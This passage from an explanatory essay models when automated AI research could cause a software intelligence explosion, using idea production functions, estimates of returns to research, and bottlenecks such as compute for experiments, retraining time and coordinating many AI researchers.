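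In this model, growth moves to a higher rate and stays there, because x is a fixed number that the user of the model supplies. In the example with b and d, by contrast, better AI would make research cheaper, which would improve AI further. Bontadini and colleagues also leave out AI's effects on basic science and most of the benefits that firms get from one another's knowledge. Their estimate could therefore be too low even if they credit AI with too much of software's recent growth.

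### Why more automation could slow knowledge growth

Cheaper research may also change which inventions firms attempt. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, treat an invention as a combination of existing ideas. For example, Edison's lighting network combined the light bulb with gas companies' method of distribution. In their model, each firm chooses the distance between the ideas it combines, meaning how different they are. Distant combinations succeed less often, but they add more to knowledge, earn more, and open more opportunities for later inventors.

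AI performs a share f of the research tasks, and people do the rest. A larger f lowers the cost of research and raises the chance of success at every distance, most of all for distant combinations. At first, firms therefore become more ambitious as f rises.

Competition has the opposite effect. A successful firm has a monopoly only until the next invention replaces its product. If r is the yearly discount rate and H is the expected number of successful inventions a year, the monopoly is worth its yearly profit divided by r + H. A radical invention shortens the firm's own monopoly because it gives rivals more to build on.

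Suppose r is 0.05 and a radical invention raises H by half. If H starts at 0.02, or one invention every 50 years, r + H goes from 0.07 to 0.08 and the monopoly loses about 13% of its value. If AI has already raised H to 0.5, r + H goes from 0.55 to 0.80 and the loss is 31%. Faster research by everyone thus makes radical inventions less attractive compared with small ones. This depends on the assumption that distant combinations open more opportunities than close ones. Bazzichi and colleagues show that without this assumption, more automation would never make firms less ambitious.

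The expected growth of knowledge is the number of inventions a year multiplied by their average size, measured in logarithms. In the main simulation, firms choose the greatest distance when AI does about 80% of the tasks. Beyond that point inventions get smaller, but they become so much more frequent that knowledge still grows faster. In another simulation, where radical inventions open more opportunities and new firms enter research more easily, distance peaks at about 25% automation and growth at about 70%. Beyond 70%, the greater frequency of inventions no longer makes up for their smaller size.

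These percentages come from chosen parameters, not from data, so they can't be used to predict when a real economy might slow down. The main simulation also assumes that AI's price rises in line with wages. The useful result is that firms' responses to one another can slow growth even while AI keeps getting better at research.

The model also contains a version of the older underinvestment problem, because inventors ignore the benefits their discoveries bring to later inventors and consumers. A planner who kept the number of research firms fixed would choose more distant combinations than the firms do, as long as each discovery multiplies the stock of knowledge by less than about 2.7. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that stronger or longer patent protection might encourage more radical research. A single developer that made most of the follow-on inventions itself would have less to fear from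 rivals but also less reason to make its own products obsolete.

In other models, growth slows for a different reason. Bazzichi and colleagues summarise two 2025 papers by the economist Joshua Gans, in which modest AI leads scientists to fill gaps in fields they already understand, and only very capable AI leads them to explore. Growth can then slow because scientists explore too widely and spread knowledge too thinly. Gans therefore disagrees with Bazzichi and colleagues about whether highly automated research would be too adventurous or too cautious, and the remedy for one problem would make the other worse.

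The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI narrows or widens research. Acharya and colleagues found that adopters' patents drew on more distant fields, but a larger share of them built on the firm's existing technology. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Hao and co-authors found in 2026 that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. A simpler explanation than competition could be that AI works best on topics with plentiful data. In biology, Hill and Stein found that after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research increased most on proteins whose structure was previously unknown. This suggests that AI can also widen research when it supplies the data that a neglected topic lacked.

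## When does research done by machines make progress accelerate?

In the example with b and d, growth became explosive only if each round of improvement took less time than the one before. Better AI shortens the rounds by adding to research effort, but each further improvement may take more effort to find, which lengthens them. Economists weigh these two effects with an equation called the idea production function. They wrote it for human researchers, but it needs only one change to describe research by machines.

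### The idea production function

The equation gives the rate of technical progress as

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort (the number of researchers, for example) and δ is a constant. The exponent λ says how well parallel effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β says how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A to get the growth rate:

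g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β).

If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that this equation covers two classic models. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so g = δR. A fixed number of researchers then keeps technology growing at a fixed rate forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. The model does not fit American history well. Research effort in the United States grew by about 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, or nearly 30-fold in total, so the model implies that productivity growth should also have become nearly 30 times as fast. Productivity growth averaged 1.41% a year, with no such rise.

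Charles Jones's model of 1995 lets β be positive. Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate n. Then R^λ grows at the rate λn, while A^β grows at the rate βg. The growth rate g can stay constant only if the two cancel, so λn = βg, and

g = (λ/β) · n = r · n.

The ratio r = λ/β (not the discount rate of the previous section) measures the returns to research, meaning the number of times technology eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 0.32 and research effort grows by 5% a year, technology grows by 1.6% a year in the long run. A one-time increase in the number of researchers raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress continues but the growth rate falls towards zero.

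### When the technology supplies the researchers

In Jones's model, the growth in research effort comes from outside, for example from a growing population. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then R = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), so g = c · A^(λ−β),

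where c combines the constants. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, the growth rate stays the same. If λ is smaller, progress slows down, though it never stops. Since r is λ/β, the three cases correspond to r above, equal to and below 1. Ideas can therefore get steadily harder to find while progress still accelerates, as long as the AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for it.

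Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. All the doublings together take

4.5 / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months,

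and at that date A becomes infinite in the model. Chan and colleagues stop the calculation earlier, at the point where growth is ten times as fast as at the start. That happens after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The 19-month figure depends heavily on the inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. Starting from that pace doubles the time to about 38 months.

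The date depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers duplicate each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same moves the date to 26 months. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, uses a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32, which put the date at seven years.

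| λ | β | r | Length of second doubling, if the first takes 4.5 months | Time until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 3.4 months | 19 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 3.7 months | 26 months |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 4.3 months | 83 months |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | Never |
| 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.70 | 6.1 months | Never |

A loop of this kind has happened before, much more slowly. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the example of world population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land and find better ways to farm, which fed still more people.

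### When machines take over one task at a time

AI is unlikely to take over all research at once. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled a gradual change, in which capital (machines and computers) takes over a growing share f of research tasks. The simplest case has σ = 1, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Research effort then grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of capital and of human researchers. If the number of people grows at the rate n and capital per person grows as fast as technology, capital grows at g + n, and research effort grows at n + fg. Jones's result becomes g = r(n + fg), so

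g = rn / (1 − rf).

Automation raises growth because better technology pays for more machines, which then do more research. With n at 1% and r at 1.4, growth is 1.4% a year without automation and 4.7% when f, the share of research tasks machines do, is half. When f reaches about 71%, rf equals 1 and no steady growth rate exists. With r at 0.32, automating every research task raises growth only from 0.32% to 0.47%.

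Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adapts this model to AI research, with a fixed stock of chips in place of capital and with σ below 1, so that every task is essential. If σ is 0.5, research effort is

R = 1 / (f²/X + (1 − f)²/L),

where L is the number of human researchers and X is the number of researchers that the AI systems running on the chips are equivalent to. Take a laboratory with 100 people and AI systems equivalent to 900, which can do half of the tasks. Its research effort is 360. If the AI systems become ten times as efficient, research effort rises only to about 396, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can instead do 90% of the tasks at the old efficiency, research effort rises to 1,000. With both improvements, it reaches about 5,300.

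AI progress therefore accelerates in this model only if both efficiency and the share of tasks that AI can do improve fast enough, which means that each has its own version of r above 1. AI never has to do every task, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking quickly.

Tadepalli estimates that r is 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the share of tasks (0.60 to 8.22). The second estimate uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, of the task length at which AI systems fail half the time. In simulations that drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of draws led to a software intelligence explosion. This is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers held fixed. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws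 where it was slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

### Estimates of r

In the long run g = rn, so the simplest way to estimate r is to divide a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. For the US economy that gives 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who assembled these data in 2020, reported 0.32 using a related method that assumes λ is 1. Erdil and colleagues fitted a model with random shocks to the same data and got about 0.25.

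The value of r is much higher for computer chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, discusses Davidson's earlier finding that between 2006 and 2022 the cost of computing on the type of chip used for AI halved about five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. That makes r about 5, or about 3 if people account for 60% of the research input and only their contribution counts. The contrast with 0.32 shows that r varies greatly between technologies, so an estimate for one is a poor guide to another.

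To estimate r for software, Erdil and colleagues studied the chess program Stockfish, which its programmers have improved frequently since 2013. They converted its gains in playing strength into savings in computing power, treating 100 rating points as roughly equal to a doubling of computing power. They estimated r at about 0.8 for chess, 1.4 for image recognition (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4), and 1.1 and 3.5 for two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. *GATE* summarises their results for software as about 1.25.

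Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, counted published papers in image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They compared the growth in papers with the fall in the computing power needed to train a system to a given level. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest and the only one whose 90% interval, about 1.1 to 3.2, lies wholly above 1.

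These estimates describe whole research fields. Ho and Whitfill set out a second method for a leading company, based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. They put the continuous yearly growth rate at 1.3 for OpenAI's spending on computing power, 0.85 for its staff and 1.1 for the efficiency of language models. They give computing power about two thirds of the weight in research. If staff have the other third, r is 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96.

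| Technology | r | What the estimate compares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25–0.32 | Total factor productivity and research spending, adjusted for wages | Erdil and colleagues, with data from Bloom and co-authors |
| Chips for AI | About 5 | Cost of computing and cumulative research spending | Davidson, in Forethought |
| Chess program | 0.8 | Computing power saved and research effort | Erdil and colleagues |
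| Image recognition | 1.4 | Training efficiency and number of researchers | Erdil and colleagues |
| Three fields of AI | 1.2–1.9 | Training efficiency and number of papers | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, using OpenAI's inputs | About 0.96 | Training efficiency, and OpenAI's staff and computing power | Calculated from Ho and Whitfill |
| AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 | Efficiency and research inputs | Tadepalli |

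### Why research effort is hard to measure

The accuracy of an estimate of r depends on how well the research counted matches the research that produced the technology. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the price of light, which has fallen for two centuries, but gave up because they could not build a series covering all the research that made light cheaper, including work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

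The same problem affects AI. Language models commonly use "residual connections", which let information skip over layers of a neural network and came largely from work on image recognition. A count of papers on language leaves that work out, while a count of all AI papers includes many that have nothing to do with language. The choice can determine whether r exceeds 1. Suppose software becomes four times as efficient while the staff of the leading companies quadruple and the whole field only doubles. Then r is 1 if measured against company staff and 2 if measured against the whole field. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic researchers, whose number has probably grown more slowly than company staff, would raise their estimates based on company data.

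Output can be just as uncertain. Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate that China's total factor productivity grew by 3.6% a year after 1978 and another that it hardly grew at all. The two differ because the second starts from a higher estimate of China's output in 1978. For AI software, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume progress was steady.

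Better statistical methods cannot fully fix such data. US productivity and research effort rose together so closely that 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that researchers have no effect on productivity. Few people would believe that, but the evidence that researchers matter has to come from elsewhere. The ratio r is easier to estimate than λ or β alone. But the date of a singularity depends on λ and β separately, as the table of doubling times shows, so it is far less certain than whether r exceeds 1.

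### From human researchers to AI

Even a perfect estimate of r for human researchers might not apply to AI. The number of human researchers grows by a few per cent a year, while an AI workforce could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that an unlimited number of them would make unlimited progress immediately. But some steps must wait for others, and the difficulty of coordination alone could make additional researchers less useful when there are already very many.

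The equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that it implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. AI progress brings more capable researchers as well as more of them, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is equivalent to. If research effort grows as A^c instead of A, progress accelerates when c × r is above 1. An r of 0.8 would be enough if c were 1.5, because doubling A would then be equivalent to having 2.8 times as many researchers. An r of 1.4 would fall just short if c were 0.7.

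Most estimates of the returns to AI research are based on the efficiency of training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running a trained model. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how similar the returns to research are for these two kinds of efficiency.

Human researchers also had a rapidly growing supply of chips, so some of the progress attributed to them in the historical estimates may have come from computing power. Under one standard assumption, Ho and Whitfill would divide all their estimates by three if the supply of chips stopped growing, which would put them all below 1.

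### Eth and Davidson's argument

Eth and Davidson combine the model and the estimates into an argument that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. They begin at the point where AI can do every part of AI research. They expect that the chips used to train such a system could then run enough copies of it to match millions of top researchers. Chan and colleagues made a similar estimate from more recent figures. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI system uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a person up to a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Both estimates assume that systems with expert ability need about as much computation to run as today's systems. Eth and Davidson allow that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's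 thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

They expect, as a rough guess, that this workforce will shorten the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two. Whether progress then speeds up further depends on r, which they explain with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, and the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and the doubling after that takes 18 papers and four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half, each later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. With λ at 1, r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

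To estimate r, Eth and Davidson start from the efficiency estimates for software and adjust them twice. They first raise them to a best guess of 1 to 4, because the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and only partly count new abilities, and each omission might double r. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run. Both adjustments are as large as the estimates themselves and rest mostly on judgement, so the result is good evidence that an explosion is possible but not that it is likely. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would accelerate if people didn't intervene to slow it.

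Progress could still be very fast if r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the software's first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and the fifth takes less than five days.

They accept that r must eventually fall, since there is some limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, but they expect that limit to be far above human ability. Humans were only the first species able to do science, and AI systems that match human researchers will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests these systems could be much improved. If r is already falling, an explosion is more likely the sooner AI automates its own research.

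### The recursive reproduction number

An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar test for AI research. His recursive reproduction number is

χa / h,

where a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and h is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next. Below 1, they fade.

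Suppose a gain could raise research productivity by 12%, three quarters of this benefit reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 8% harder. The reproduction number is then 9/8, or about 1.1. If only half of the benefit reached the next system, it would be 6/8. When AI does all the research and the full benefit reaches the next system, a is λ and h is β, so the reproduction number equals r. Burtsev's version also applies while people still do part of the research.

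Progress can be fast without being self-sustaining. In Burtsev's basic model, more money or chips speeds up research without changing the reproduction number, so a company can improve its systems quickly while the number is well below 1. The number can also pass 1 unnoticed, because the acceleration is very weak at first.

Burtsev also includes the delay between an improvement and its use in the next system, which the singularity calculation leaves out. With a reproduction number of 1.39 and a six-month delay, the effect of a small improvement would take at least about 13 months to double, even if the company did an enormous amount of research in that time, and longer if it did less. At that reproduction number, only shorter development cycles could lower the minimum.

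The test can also give a different result for a group of companies than for each company alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own improvements and gains another 0.5 from the other's published work or from staff who change jobs. The number for the pair is 1.1, so progress can sustain itself across the industry even though neither company could sustain it alone.

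Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related test and apply it to current data. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate a rise of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their engineers. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the figure has been increasing.

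## What could hold back automated AI research?

A growing AI workforce speeds up research only if it has everything else research needs. It may have to wait for people to do tasks AI can't do, for chips to run experiments and train new models, or for some AIs to finish work that others depend on. Any of these delays could keep progress from accelerating even if r, the returns to research, is above 1.

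### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

In Tadepalli's model, AI can do a share f of research tasks, L people do the rest, and σ is below 1, so every task is essential. Even with unlimited computing power, research effort can't exceed

L · (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks. All the people can then work on the other 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people as before. If σ were 0, all the tasks would have to advance at the same rate, and research effort could rise at most tenfold. A higher σ raises this ceiling because abundant AI work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce human work on the rest. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of L.

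| σ | AI does 50% of tasks | AI does 90% | AI does 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 6 | 366 | 134,000 |

Tadepalli's main estimates use a σ of 0.61. At that value, with AI doing 90% of the tasks, AI systems equivalent to 100 times the human staff raise research effort to 68 times what the staff could do alone. If the systems then become 100 times as efficient, research effort rises only to 315 times what the staff could do alone.

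If AI keeps getting more efficient but learns no new tasks, research effort climbs towards a fixed ceiling while each further improvement gets harder to find, so progress slows. Learning new tasks raises the ceiling, but progress still slows unless the ceiling rises fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of research.

If AI learns new tasks but gets no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and total research effort can't exceed the number of people plus the number of researchers the AI systems are equivalent to. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 100 people and AI systems equivalent to 900, research effort reaches 1,000 once AI can do 90% of the tasks, and learning the last 10% doesn't increase it.

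To turn this into two conditions, Tadepalli assumes that a 1% rise in the level of AI technology makes AI η% more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ%. Progress keeps accelerating only if

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1,

where λ and β have the same meaning as in the idea production function. The left side of the first condition is the returns to efficiency, and that of the second is the returns to capability. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

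Both returns can be estimated from growth rates. Each year, AI systems became about 2.5 times as efficient at fixed tasks, and the staff of leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli uses these rates to estimate the returns to efficiency at 1.07. The 2.5 figure is the average of four estimates that range from 1.1 to 3.2. The lowest would put the returns at about 0.1 and the highest at about 1.4.

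METR's measure of AI capability, the length of tasks that AI can complete, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. The spread of task lengths in METR's tests suggests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. These figures give an estimate of 3.45 for the returns to capability, but the 60% figure depends on just 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour lowers the estimate to about 1.4.

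In Tadepalli's simulations, returns to efficiency were lower than returns to capability in 80% of cases. An explosion occurred in 49% of cases, and in another 37% capability improved fast enough for an explosion but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too weak and come from a period when people did most of the research.

The tasks left to people might not hold research back for long. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's model could even understate AI's abilities, since it treats an AI system that surpasses the best human researchers at a task as merely a cheaper way of doing that task.

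Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI can improve only some of the algorithms that go into a model. If training involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by just under half, and any further gains on that process save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

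### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released. Tadepalli's model does not include experiments.

If thought and experiments complement each other, a growing AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips will eventually be held back by how many experiments it can run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI on this objection. Epoch AI accepted that progress could accelerate for a while before this happens. How long depends on how strongly the two complement each other, and Epoch AI knew of no good estimate.

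Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ, which measures how easily researchers' labour can replace computing power. If σ is 2, a company uses about 2% more computing per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing. Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages.

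Their basic model gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means that labour can easily replace computing power. Their second model uses the number of experiments near the scale of a company's largest models instead of raw computing power, and gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). Since σ can't be negative, they treat this as roughly zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

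An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company with a constant staff uses 100 times as much of it. A tenfold change in relative prices has led to a hundredfold change in the ratio of computing to labour, so σ is 2. Now suppose the company's largest model also needs 100 times as much computing as before. The company can run only as many full-scale experiments as it used to, and each costs ten times as much relative to wages. Even at that higher price, it has not replaced any of them with labour, so σ is 0.

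The choice between the two models matters a great deal for a software intelligence explosion:

- If σ is above 1, a large enough AI workforce can make up for the fixed supply of chips, and an explosion requires only that r be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must be above 1. With a weight of one third, r has to exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could also cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

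Their data can't settle which model is right. They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had a single figure for research computing, from OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption is a particular problem for the second model because it means the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed.

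The basic model has problems too. Taking account of the size of the largest models changed its estimate of σ, which should not have happened if the basic model were correct. Whitfill and Wu report that the results are qualitatively similar in all their robustness checks, but one check, which prices computing differently, lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

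They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Using AI systems as the labour would make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Even a good estimate of σ might not hold for long. In an online discussion, Whitfill agreed that σ might change as the industry grows and AI takes over from human researchers. If σ fell below 1, an explosion could start and then lose momentum.

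### Getting more from each experiment

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of them. This is true for experiments of a fixed size, but Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't increase the number of full-scale experiments, because they raise the effective size of the largest models just as much. To get around this limit, researchers must learn more from small experiments or choose their experiments better.

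In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much computing power better research choices save. They gave AI models eight research tasks in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. They also had 24 human experts attempt the tasks under the same limits, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

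The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate of about 16-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If judgement improved as fast in real AI research as on these tasks, those gains could contribute more to research than the growth in chips does now.

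Gains may be slower in practice for several reasons. The tasks come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the research problems, so the results don't show whether AI can pick problems worth solving. The quality of the models' final results, as opposed to how quickly they reached a given result, has doubled only about every 15 months.

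Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. An AI system classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The human experts invented nothing new either, so the tasks may have been too short or routine to reveal originality.

One of their smaller tests examined whether more thinking can replace computing power. They had an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. It became 1.38 times as efficient with computing power, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Researchers can skip an experiment if they already know its result, so another test measured how well models could predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most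 accurate prediction possible. On the current trend, models would close 90% of it by late 2030.

Better judgement could make the feedback loop much stronger than Cunningham and colleagues estimated. They calculated that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 9%, short of the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration, but they left out the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that since December 2025 the efficiency of experiments on their tasks has doubled with every 4.6 points. If AI directed all of a laboratory's research and this trend held there, the loop would sustain itself as long as each point also let AI researchers do at least about 21% more work with the same computing power. Cunningham and colleagues put that gain at 15 to 30%. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself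 only if the gain was in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

### The time it takes to train a new model

AI systems that discover a better training method don't immediately become better researchers. Someone must first train a new model with it, which takes about three months for a leading system. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow such an explosion but not prevent it.

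One rough estimate is that software efficiency must double five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which the developer can achieve by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model faster. The pace of progress then doubles after every six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, two are needed with it, so retraining matters most in the most extreme scenarios.

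Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes 100 days. With one set of assumptions, software efficiency becomes infinite after about 16 months, compared with five months if no retraining is needed. If training takes 30 days at the start, this happens after 10 months. The delay is much longer than in the first calculation because the developer has had no time to shorten its training runs in advance. Retraining would therefore cause less delay if AI took over research gradually.

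Developers can improve an existing model without training a new one by giving it better tools or instructions, making it cheaper to run, or fine-tuning it. Forethought leaves these improvements out of the simulation with retraining, so the delay could be shorter. But both calculations assume that developers can keep shortening training runs indefinitely.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much depends on that assumption. He calls the length of one round of the feedback loop its generation time. If a round always takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the level of AI technology can't become infinite by any given date, however large the additions are. It could only do so if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

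Suppose the first round of automated AI research takes three months and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 30 months. But if no round can take less than two weeks, rounds stop getting shorter after about 25 months. If each round makes AI 10% more capable, capability then grows exponentially, roughly tenfold a year.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects the gains from redesigning them to run out quickly. Better ways of training a model take months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. A rule that people must review each new system would also set a minimum. Progress could still be extremely fast under these limits, but growth rates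 that rise from month to month, for example from 10% to 20% to 30%, are not in themselves evidence that a growth model with a finite end date is right.

### Coordinating a very large workforce

Even with enough chips and short training runs, a million AI researchers would need a million different useful things to do. The idea production function doesn't include this limit. Even if λ is 0.5, it implies that a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast.

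Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that hires engineers to reduce the cost of making robots. Its productivity will not double in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers it hires, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it. Better tools can relax this limit. For instance, an accurate simulation of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once.

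Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current parallelization technology can put to use. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example of this technology, because it lets one project make good use of more computing power.

What happens after AI automates research depends on how quickly this technology improves. Suppose that each doubling of AI technology makes further progress twice as hard and gives a laboratory the equivalent of 2.8 times as many researchers, and that λ is 1. The table uses these invented numbers to show Trammell's three cases once coordination has become the limit.

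| How parallelization technology improves | Researchers the laboratory can use after each doubling | Growth rate of AI technology after each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | 2.8 times as many | Rises by 40% |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than AI technology | 2.4 times as many | Rises by 20% |
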